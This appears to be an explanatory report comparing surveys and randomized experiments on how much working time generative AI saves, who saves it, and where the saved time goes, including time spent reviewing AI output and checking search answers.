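Lazer and colleagues also valued each saved hour according to the worker's household income. The 10% of workers with the most valuable savings received 68% of the total value, because high earners save more hours and each hour is assigned a higher value. Household income is a rough measure of what an hour of someone's work is worth, since it includes a partner's earnings.

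The survey is much larger than the tracker, but its respondents chose to take surveys through an online marketplace, whereas the Gallup Panel uses random sampling. The researchers set quotas by age, gender and race in each state and weighted the answers, but neither step corrects for how comfortable respondents are with software.

### Why the estimates range from two hours to eleven

Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, report much larger savings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and found that its products saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 3.3 to 5 hours over five days, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). In *AI at Work* (2026), by the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, 52% of regular AI users saved at least eight hours a week. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds,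 Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), published by the workplace software company Glean, reports savings of 11 hours a week.

| Survey | Whose savings the figure describes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64, with non-users at zero | 2.2% of work hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Workers who used AI in the past week | 30% would have needed three hours more or longer |
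| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | All workers, including non-users | 9% save eight hours or more a week |
| BCG, 2026 | Regular AI users | 52% save eight hours or more a week |
| OpenAI, in Bloomberg, December 2025 | Workers at 100 companies | 40 to 60 minutes a day |
| Hinds and colleagues, 2026 | Workers in digital jobs | 11 hours a week |

In the Northeastern survey, 9% of all workers save eight hours or more, but among AI users the share is 20%. BCG's 52% is still more than twice as high, so leaving out non-users explains only part of the gap. BCG's sample probably contains more people whose work suits AI. Even its "frontline employees" are white-collar staff, whereas the Northeastern survey includes cooks and nurses.

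Even within a single survey, the average time saved depends on who counts as a user. Nordqvist reports that 45.2% of employed adults in the tracker used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, and 39.2% had used it in the past week. Dividing the same total savings among the larger group would reduce the average from 2.2 hours to 1.9. Definitions also differ between surveys. Gallup's threshold of a few times a week is stricter than Northeastern's monthly one, and someone who used AI once last week would count as a user in the tracker but not as a frequent user for Gallup.

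The form of the question also affects the result. If the top range is "more than 4" hours, someone who saved five hours gives the same answer as someone who saved twenty. A question about savings per day can lead people to think of a good day and apply it to the whole week. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* instead asked about individual tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. In the Northeastern survey, by contrast, about 73% of users said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Both results can be true, since one much faster task can save an hour in a week even if AI makes no difference to the rest. But people who report on a whole week may remember the successes better than the tasks where AI didn't help.

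The figure of 11 hours looks high next to the tracker, where workers who use generative AI spend roughly 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week on it (6.3% of all work hours, divided among the 39.2% of workers who use it). To save 11 hours in that time, they would have to do more than 17 hours' worth of work, at 2.7 times their normal speed. The claim is less extreme for workers in digital jobs, who probably use AI for longer than that. Still, companies like Glean and OpenAI have a commercial interest in reporting large savings, unlike the Census Bureau and the economists who run the tracker.

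### Who saves the time

Savings differ so much between groups that an average says little about any one of them. The Northeastern survey gives the share of all workers in each group, users or not, who say AI saves them at least an hour a week:

| Characteristic | Group with larger share | Group with smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduate degree: 59% | High school graduates: 20% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 54% | Under $50,000: 19% |
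| Industry | Information and technology: 74% | Hospitality or service: 20% |
| Age | 25 to 44: 39% | 18 to 24: 25% |
| Sex | Men: 38% | Women: 27% |

Much of the difference by education comes from who uses AI at all. Of workers with a graduate degree, 74% use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. About 80% of users with a graduate degree save time, compared with 67% of users with a high school education, calculated by dividing the share of each group who save time by the share who use AI. Workers with a graduate degree are therefore about three times as likely to save time among all workers, but only about a fifth more likely among users. They may still save more hours each, because these figures count someone who saves one hour the same as someone who saves ten.

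*AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos, shows a similar divide in use. Half of workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no college degree never use AI at work, while 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally.

The tracker shows that time savings vary by occupation and industry. In November 2024, workers in computing and mathematics saved 2.5% of their working time, while those in personal services saved 0.4%. Occupations that spent ten percentage points more of their working time using AI saved about 1.7 points more time. In management occupations, savings rose from 2.5% of hours at the end of 2024 to 3.5% in early 2026, when the figure for all workers was 2.2%, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database of economic statistics. BCG found differences by rank even among regular users, with 60% of leaders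 saving at least eight hours a week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees.

The share of workers who save time with AI does not rise or fall steadily with age. The youngest workers in the Northeastern survey were the least likely to save time, and the share for those aged 45 to 64 was only slightly higher, at 28%. Many workers under 25 have junior jobs in shops and restaurants, which may explain their low share better than reluctance to use AI. The Census Bureau, which groups everyone from 18 to 49 together, found that they were somewhat more likely than older workers to write with AI (34% against 29%), but found no statistically significant difference in searching with it.

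Men and women who use AI at work differ mainly in how often they use it. In the Census survey, 30% of male users had used AI every day in the past week, compared with 17% of female users. Similar shares had not used it at all that week (29% of male users and 32% of female users). Among all workers, men were also more likely than women to search with AI (42% compared with 31%).

Users with training also reported saving more time. About a third of users in the Northeastern survey had received formal training from their employer, and 83% of them said AI saved them an hour a week or more, compared with 67% of those without it. Employers probably offer training first where they expect AI to be useful, so the difference is not due to training alone.

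The people who benefit also tend to have better jobs already. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), conducted with two nonprofits and a research institute, surveyed more than 17,000 workers. It defines a quality job by fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, opportunities for growth, a voice in decisions, and a sustainable schedule. Of employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have such a job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Jobs for the Future, one of the partners, dates the survey to early 2026 in its own *The American Job Quality Study* (2026).

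Regular AI users in the study report working faster and finding creative solutions, according to *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026), but the study did not measure hours saved. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees are weekly users and 54% have not used AI at work, and that the benefits are concentrated among people likely to hold senior positions. Using a chatbot is unlikely to have turned many poor jobs into good ones within a few years. The study's definition of job quality also includes having a say in how the employer introduces technology. People with that influence can more easily get the tools they want, which would produce a link between AI use and job quality even if AI improved nobody's job.

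People with the same job title can differ widely in how much they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about the main tasks in their occupations and found that in most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. Dolan reports that those who used it for one task were also more likely to use it for others and at home. Perhaps some workers use AI more because they have taken the time to learn it.

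### What the hours imply for frequent users

Gallup's frequent users probably save more than the tracker's average of about two hours, because that average includes many people who use AI less often. In the tracker's survey of November 2024, savings of at least four hours were about three times as common among workers who had used generative AI every working day of the previous week (33.5%) as among those who had used it on only one day (11.5%). About half of Gallup's frequent users work with AI daily.

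The frequent users in Gallup's November survey are thus more educated, more senior and probably more often male than the workforce as a whole, and they have more time to save. Employees who start using AI frequently in the coming years may save less. So far, newcomers don't appear to be lowering the average in the tracker, since savings per user held steady or rose slightly while the number of users grew. But early users may have learned to save more over the same period, which would hide smaller savings among newcomers.

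The size of the saving also helps explain why a worker might notice a change in some activities but not others. A saving of 2.2 hours a week is about 26 minutes a working day. If searching and writing each accounted for a third of it, a user would spend about nine minutes less on each per day. Someone who writes for an hour a day could well notice that. The remaining nine minutes, spread over summarizing, administration and other tasks, would be much harder to notice.

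A worker can also save time on each document without spending less time writing overall. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers at places where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% at places where only a few people use it. Employees who fill the saved hours with extra writing could accurately report large savings to Lazer and colleagues and "no change" to Gallup.

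## Surveys of where the saved time goes

An employee who spends two hours a week less on searching and writing must spend those hours on something else, at work or outside it. For any worker, the changes across all activities add up to the change in total working time:

change in searching + change in writing + change in collaboration + change in everything else = change in total hours.

"Everything else" includes prompting an AI and checking its output, other tasks, and breaks during the working day. The time budget leaves out mental effort because it isn't a use of time. For example, an employee might spend an hour less each week searching and an hour and a half less writing, with no change in collaboration. If prompting and checking take up one of those two and a half hours, the rest must go to other tasks, breaks or an earlier finish.

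Kemp reports the direction of the first three terms for frequent AI users. The other two have to come from other surveys. Most of these, like Gallup's, report shares of people instead of minutes, so their results cannot simply be added up in a time budget.

### What Danish workers expected to do with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers how they would use time saved by AI chatbots and compared users' official records of hours and pay with those of non-users. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2024, and about 25,000, at 7,000 workplaces, completed the survey. Respondents resembled the population sampled in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth. The researchers also randomly varied the incentives for taking part to check whether missing reluctant respondents had skewed the results, and found no sign that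 it had.

The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time on at least one typical task. The respondents were teachers, journalists, software developers, office clerks, legal professionals, and people working in accounting, marketing, HR, customer service, IT support or financial advice. Like Gallup's frequent users, these workers probably write and search more than the average employee.

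Three quarters of those who had ever used a chatbot for work said it saved them time, and 16% said it saved more than an hour on the days they used it. Humlum and Vestergaard converted the answers into a share of working time, assuming an eight-hour day:

share of hours saved = minutes saved per day of use × share of working days with use ÷ 480.

In the Danish study, the middle answer, between 15 minutes and an hour per day of use, was counted as 37.5 minutes. Someone who gave that answer saved 7.8% of their working hours if they used a chatbot every day, but only 1.6% if they used it once a week. The average for all users was 3%, or 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week. AI users in the euro area reported a much higher median of three hours a week in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). However, the Danish average includes people who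 had tried a chatbot only a few times.

The survey then asked what workers expected to do if a chatbot saved them time on a task. The table gives the answers of users who reported saving time, for six of the occupations and for all 11 together.

| Occupation | Average share of hours saved, all users | Spend more time on other tasks | Complete more of the same tasks | Take more breaks | Take more leisure time |
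|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% | 8% |
| HR professionals | 3.5% | 90% | 22% | 9% | 7% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Financial advisors | 1.9% | 87% | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 7% | 6% |

Workers could choose more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%. At most 13% chose breaks or leisure, which would be the share if nobody chose both. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the answers as a description of how workers reallocate their time, but the question was about what workers expected to do. People may plan to start the next task but take a break first, or may not like to tell a government office that they would take a break. The share who chose other tasks also barely varies with how much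 time people save. Marketing professionals save almost nine times as large a share of their hours as teachers do, yet about 85% of each group chose other tasks. This answer may reflect people's general idea of what they do at work more than their memory of particular hours.

"Other tasks" is also a broad category that could include a long-postponed project, an extra meeting, or correcting what the chatbot wrote. A worker could choose it even if the employer had not assigned more work.

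The question offered no option for spending longer on a task to do it better. In a separate question, 53% of users said chatbots had improved the quality of their work. The share ranged from 32% of teachers to 70% of marketing professionals. A better first draft can raise quality without taking extra time, so these answers don't show whether workers used the time they saved to improve their work.

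### New tasks, recorded hours and pay

Chatbots also created work for some users. Where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a chatbot or training, 12% of users said chatbots had increased their workload. About 5% had more of the same tasks, and 8% had new kinds of tasks. In workplaces with an active policy, about 17% of users had new kinds of tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks into categories based on the workers' descriptions. About 42% involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas, and 35% involved reviewing AI output or ensuring that its use followed ethical and legal rules. About a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing guidelines for its use. Some of this work fell to people who didn't use AI themselves, so a survey of frequent users would miss it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported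 new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

Workers who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks. The new tasks may have taken up the saved time, but heavy AI users would probably have both larger savings and more AI-related work anyway.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in users' recorded hours and pay after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with changes among similar non-users. Up to December 2024, the differences in both were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect on earnings even among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than non-users, by 9% where employers encouraged chatbots and 4% where they did not, but the gap existed before ChatGPT and was due to differences in who took up chatbots.

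If users' recorded hours had fallen by the full 3%, the drop would have exceeded the 2% limit. Most of the saved time therefore seems to have stayed within recorded working hours. The records don't show whether users worked or rested during those hours, and they may also miss small changes at the end of the day. A salaried employee who leaves 14 minutes early, about 3% of an eight-hour day, may still have the same hours on the payslip.

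Pay is also evidence of where the saved time goes, because employers might be expected to reward workers who use it to produce more. Almost 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, which matches the records. The exception was users who moved to a new occupation, often a better-paid one. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise the average for all users.

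An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%. The March 2026 version rules out only effects larger than 2% but reaches the same conclusion. It still relies on the survey from late 2024, two years before Gallup asked about searching and writing. Larger time savings from newer tools could have changed hours or pay since 2024.

### Time spent checking and correcting

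Commercial surveys give more detail on the work that AI adds. The market research firm Nielsen surveyed 1,701 directors and senior managers for monday.com, which sells work management software. According to Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026), the survey ran in April 2026 in seven countries, at organizations with at least 500 employees.

*AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 60% of the 350 British respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent on administrative tasks such as emails and status updates. But 44% said they now spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output. The share reporting this increase was 52% in the United States, 59% in Australia and 27% in Germany. These managers may well have written less and read more, a shift that Gallup's four items would show only in part. They might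 count guiding their team as collaboration, but reading a report alone fits none of the items.

Learning to use AI also takes time. In the same survey, 55% of British respondents said that finding and testing worthwhile uses took more effort than it saved. Since 60% reported less administrative work, at least 15% must have given both answers. Both can be true, because a manager can save an hour on email and spend it testing a new tool. This effort should decrease once people know what AI is good for, unless they have to start again with each new model.

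Ordinary workers also check AI output that colleagues send them. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, hired the polling company Pollfish to survey 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 53% of the AI users received AI-made work that needed substantial correction at least once a month, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing such material. An hour a week would cancel about half of the two hours that American users typically say AI saves them, though some of that hour would have gone to reviewing colleagues' work even without AI.

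### Workslop

In 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to one part of this problem. They defined it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). An example would be a long, well-formatted report that leaves out the one figure the reader needs.

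BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers surveyed had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. The Decoder reports that 40% of it came from coworkers of similar rank, 18% went from staff to managers and 16% went from managers to staff.

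Recipients said they lost an average of one hour and 56 minutes per incident, but AB magazine reports that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. They would have lost the rest anyway, perhaps because the sender does poor work with or without a chatbot. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a 10,000-person company. If this counts the full time spent on each incident, the part due to AI is closer to $32 a month, or $1.5 million a year. The 20-minute estimate is itself uncertain, since recipients had to imagine what the same colleague would have produced without AI. They may also blame AI for some bad work that a person did without it.

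Workslop matters for the time budget because one person can save time at another's expense. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by having AI draft a report, and three colleagues each spend 20 minutes longer making sense of it:

team's net saving = 30 − (3 × 20) = −30 minutes.

The sender could correctly tell Gallup that writing takes less time, although the team has lost half an hour. The colleagues might report spending more time on collaboration, or they might count the extra reading as ordinary work and report no change. Workslop could therefore still be occurring even though most frequent users notice no change in collaboration. That result does suggest that, for most of them, any extra time dealing with colleagues is either too small to notice or offset by savings elsewhere.

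### More work or an earlier finish

Hubstaff also asked people what they did with the time they saved. The most common answer was that they finished work earlier (39%), while 26% used the time for additional tasks and 15% said little changed. In the Danish survey, 85% expected to spend more time on other tasks, but the two questions differed. Danish workers could choose several answers, and "other tasks" covered work they already had, whereas Hubstaff asked about additional tasks. "Finished work earlier" is also ambiguous, because it can mean going home at four or handing in a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday and then starting the next one.

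In the same poll, 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using AI, and only 5% said their workload expectations had fallen. Lazer and colleagues found a similar pattern, with rising expectations most common in workplaces where almost everyone used AI. More people faced higher expectations than put their saved time into extra tasks. Some may meet the new expectations by doing their usual tasks faster, and others may not meet them. The poll does not establish that AI caused the higher expectations, because employees with growing workloads have more reason to start using AI.

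Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce. It also has a commercial interest in both findings. Its chief executive said that most organizations fail to turn the time AI saves into capacity, a problem that would give employers a reason to track time.

Hubstaff's wording doesn't establish whether its respondents worked shorter days, but many managers in the monday.com survey said that they did. In that survey, 43% of British directors and senior managers said AI had shortened their working day, compared with 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France. With 350 British respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the British lead over the Americans could be due to chance. The answers are also self-reports, and at least one analysis of software records points the other way. *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*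 was published by ActivTrak, a company that sells monitoring software.

*Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2 December 2026) contrasts the bosses' view with that of "normal workers", most of whom disagree. The bosses' answers probably come from the monday.com survey, which also covered the article's other topic, AI in staff appraisals. If so, the workers' view must have another source, because monday.com sampled only directors and senior managers. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, since 57% of the British bosses did not report a shorter day either. A real difference is still plausible, because senior managers use AI more often than their staff and usually have more say over when they stop work, while employees on fixed shifts have to stay even if they finish early.

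The most favourable figures on rest come from a survey of more than 1,000 office and other knowledge workers by the polling company Morning Consult for Zoom, which sells software for online meetings. Royle reports in *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* that 70% of AI users said it helped them step away from their screens. The 80% she cites on real breaks said they would use the time that way, though she writes that workers are doing so. Three quarters of all respondents still ate lunch at their desks. The Danish question also concerned intentions, and only 7% expected to take more breaks. Much of that difference could come from asking about breaks alone instead of listing them beside other uses of the time.

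The surveys suggest that other work absorbs most of the saved time. The main evidence is the Danish survey, which has no commercial sponsor and draws its sample from official registers, and the absence of a large fall in recorded hours. Hubstaff's finding on higher expectations also supports this. The evidence that people use the time to rest comes mostly from commercial surveys, though official records would miss small breaks and early finishes. More than half of Danish users reported better work, which suggests that AI improves quality, but the people who have to use the results complain about workslop.

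Both can also be true of one person. A worker who saves two hours a week might spend 90 minutes on other tasks and leave half an hour early on Friday. The Danish and Hubstaff surveys asked how people used the time they saved, or expected to use it, but not how many minutes went to each use.

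## Controlled experiments on searching and writing

Randomized experiments avoid the problems with memory and selection that affect the surveys. Several have timed people writing and searching, the two activities that Gallup's frequent users report spending less time on. Participants nearly always worked alone, so the results have little bearing on collaboration.

### Writing with ChatGPT in 2023

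In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) timed professionals at writing tasks about two months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version of the study covers 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff. Each completed two tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI, and participants earned a bonus for better grades.

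The group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The group with access took 11 minutes, or 40%, less, and its grades were 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect on people who used ChatGPT, because a fifth of the group with access chose not to use it and 10% to 20% of the other group used it anyway. Participants with low grades on the first task wrote better and faster with ChatGPT, while those with high grades only became faster.

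Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In that group, ChatGPT could improve only the quality of the text. Grades rose, but by too little to rule out chance. Similarly, an employee who always sets aside Friday morning for a weekly report may write a better one with AI and correctly tell Gallup that writing takes as long as before.

### From drafting to revising

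A chatbot saves writing time by replacing most of the first draft. The writer has to explain what the text is for, read what comes back and revise it, so

time saved = drafting time avoided − (prompting + reading + extra revising).

In Noy and Zhang's working paper, participants without ChatGPT said they spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Drafting time fell from about 13 minutes to 4 or fewer, while editing time rose from about 7 minutes to 8 or more. The drop in writing time is smaller if editing counts as writing.

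Participants appear to have edited less than they reported. The researchers saved a copy of each text every minute, and people who said they had edited the chatbot's text kept working on it for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted the chatbot's first answer unchanged. The saved copies would not show time spent reading a draft without changing it, which may explain part of the gap, but some participants may also have overestimated how much they edited.

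Participants who spent longer editing the pasted text did not get better grades, and the graders rated ChatGPT's unedited answers as highly as the texts participants submitted with its help. For these tasks, then, people could skip most of the revising without lowering their grades. Skipping it is less likely to be harmless when someone will rely on facts in the text. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which a weekly set of AI-made study materials took, by one person's estimate, about 30 minutes to produce and verify. Checking took most of that time and generating the material took almost none, which shows how a writing task can become mainly a reading task.

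### Smaller savings in later writing experiments

Later experiments with more demanding tasks found smaller savings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one in which law students with GPT-4 needed 22% less time on average to draft documents such as a contract and a client memo. The review concludes that AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing, often by a lot, but does not always improve its quality.

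In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 AI models or to no AI. Their tasks included writing analytical reports, interpreting statistical tests and making slides. People without AI took just under 27 minutes on average. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Merali found that AI saved about 2.4 minutes, or 9%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about six minutes saved to a minute and a half lost, so the experiment does not establish that AI saved any time on average.

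Merali's headline figure is that AI raised earnings per minute by 81%. Participants received a fixed $15 for any acceptable piece of work, so faster workers earned more per minute. The 81% is relative to a baseline of $0.69 a minute, which comes from a regression. Participants without AI actually averaged $0.98 a minute, and the gain is 57% of that.

Average earnings per minute can rise by 57% even when average time falls by only 9%, if some people become much faster. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a task that pays $15, or $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 12 minutes and earns $1.25 a minute, while the other takes 42 minutes and earns about $0.36. Their average time has fallen by 10%, but their average earnings have risen by about 60%, to $0.80 a minute. Merali's results would fit a similar pattern, in which AI makes some people much faster and does little for others or slows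 them down.

The 9% also averages over old and new models. In Merali's data, each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task. This estimate treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the difference between having AI and not having it. If the trend is right, a model from mid-2025 would shorten a task by about a fifth compared with no AI.

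Time fell faster, by about 11% a year, on tasks that were mainly analysis and writing. On tasks that required other software or long documents, it fell by about 5% a year, which could be due to chance. In one of these tasks, managers had to use two International Monetary Fund publications to correct a junior analyst's report that was full of wrong figures. A chatbot can rewrite such a report in seconds, but somebody still has to find the right figures. Participants could use AI only through a text chat, and Merali notes that AI companies already offered far more capable tools for such work.

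Merali also had graders score the models' unaided work on the analytical tasks. The weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 7, and people working with them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but people working with them also scored about 4.3. Revising improved poor drafts but made good ones worse, although some participants may have used little of what the model wrote. Still, for self-contained tasks like these, people with the best models could apparently have saved more time and received better grades by changing less.

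### Searching with an AI tool in 2023

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned 90 Americans to use either an ordinary search engine or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. In each of five tasks, participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. Those with the search engine could look up each measurement and work out the ratios, while those with the AI tool could ask for the comparison directly.

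| Average per task | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, task on which the AI tended to err | 93% | 47% |

AI users took about half as long but sent only about a quarter fewer queries. Much of the time saved must therefore have come from the steps between queries, when search engine users open pages, look for the right number and compare it with others. The AI users also put more into each query, often naming both cars and both measurements.

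For the last task, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the AI tended to report with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made a large car appear to have very little room. None of the participants who received the wrong answer asked again about the figure, and afterwards AI users rated their tool as no less reliable than search engine users rated theirs. Someone who opens several pages may notice that two of them disagree, which isn't possible with a single answer.

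*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment in which all 120 participants used an AI tool, which marked uncertain numbers in red for some of them. On the task with the error, 26% of people who saw no marking chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw the red marking and 58% of those who also saw reliable numbers in green. Most people who saw the colours sent a second query, which took up part of the time saved by using the tool.

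GPT-3.5 answered from its training and gave no sources. Current AI search tools usually look things up and link to the pages they used, which should make errors rarer and checking easier. But the links help only people who open them, and in a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people rarely did. Even with ChatGPT, where they checked most, they hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

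### The time it takes to check an answer

How much time AI saves on searching depends on how often people check its answers and how long each check takes:

time saved per question = time for an ordinary search − (time to get the AI's answer + share of answers checked × time per check).

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to check each answer from an AI. They gave each of 162 Americans 15 answers that AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted plausible errors, so on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation written by an AI.

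| Help with checking | Time per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 26% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of answers each group accepted. People with the AI explanation saved 20 seconds per answer, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which the check was meant to catch. They were still almost as accurate overall because they seldom rejected a correct answer. The three paragraphs gave a better balance between saving time and catching errors, though people with the full text seemed to do somewhat better on answers that drew on several parts of an article.

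People with the full article also rated their mental workload higher, at 11.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with about 9.6 in the other two groups. Checking against a whole document is thus harder as well as slower, at least for people who have not read it before.

Irons and colleagues told participants where to look, but in a real search people often have to work that out themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people chose claims to check in news articles and looked for evidence with several tools. On average, they reached six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. The claims did not come from a chatbot, but checking an AI answer that cites no sources is much the same task.

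The table below combines these times with the 1.8 minutes that AI saved per task in the car experiment. The tasks differed, so the proportions are only rough.

| Method of checking | Time per check | Saving if every answer is checked | Share of answers that can be checked before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 minutes | – |
| Reading the full source | 0.8 minutes | 1 minute | All |
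| Repeating the search in the ordinary way | 3.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes | 53% |
| Open-ended fact-checking | 4 minutes | −2.2 minutes | 45% |

*Rethinking Search* (2025), a study of university students, suggests that such losses occur in practice. Students who used only GPT finished their academic tasks in about 19 minutes, compared with 24 for those who used only Google. Students who used both took 30 minutes, but their answers were the most accurate. An employee who asks a chatbot and then checks the answer on Google may likewise spend more time searching than before and have good reason to do so.

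AI can also help people find the evidence they need to check something. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between a document's text and its figures. Participants with the links gave better answers but were not measurably faster, possibly because they found details sooner and then spent the time they saved double-checking them.

Comparing pages also teaches people about the subject. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarizes seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an AI summary gained shallower knowledge than those who followed search links, even when the core facts were the same. This hardly matters when someone needs a single fact, but a consultant who has to answer a client's questions the next day may need to search again.

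### AI summaries in everyday searches

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied searches that people made for their own purposes. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews, the summaries Google places on many results pages, from a randomly chosen group, and almost nobody noticed.

Summaries appeared, or would have appeared if the extension had not hidden them, in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summaries opened an average of 0.38 outside pages, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8%, according to ProMarket. The summaries did not change how many searches people made. ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that people who saw summaries and opened a page stayed on it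 about as long as people without summaries. Any time saved must therefore come mainly from opening fewer pages.

That saving is probably small. Users in the two groups made about 91 searches each in two weeks, and roughly 38 of those would have triggered a summary. At 0.23 fewer pages for each of those 38 searches, the summaries saved each person about nine page visits. If each visit took a minute, that is less than five minutes a week, before subtracting the time spent reading the summaries. Both groups also found it equally easy to find information.

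Gallup's frequent users who report spending less time searching have probably noticed a larger change than the browser experiment measured. They may use chatbots for questions that would otherwise take many searches, which the experiment was not designed to capture. The experiment also covered only desktop searches and did not separate work from private use.

### From a set task to a working week

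Experimental tasks must be ones that strangers can complete in half an hour from written instructions, which a chatbot can also follow. Much of the information needed for office writing isn't in any instructions. Two weeks after their experiment, Noy and Zhang asked participants about their real jobs. Those who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness there at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experimental task. About a third of those who didn't use it said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products.

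The percentage saved therefore applies only to part of the week's writing. If an employee writes for ten hours a week and spends four of them on self-contained documents, a 40% saving on those four hours is 1.6 hours, or 16% of all writing time. At Merali's 9%, the saving is about 22 minutes. Some savings last beyond a single task. *Verified, not generated* cites a randomized trial in schools in which teachers with ChatGPT spent 31% less time each week planning lessons, and their plans were not measurably worse. But lesson planning is a recurring job that suits a chatbot unusually well, and the trial did not include a separate step for verifying the material.

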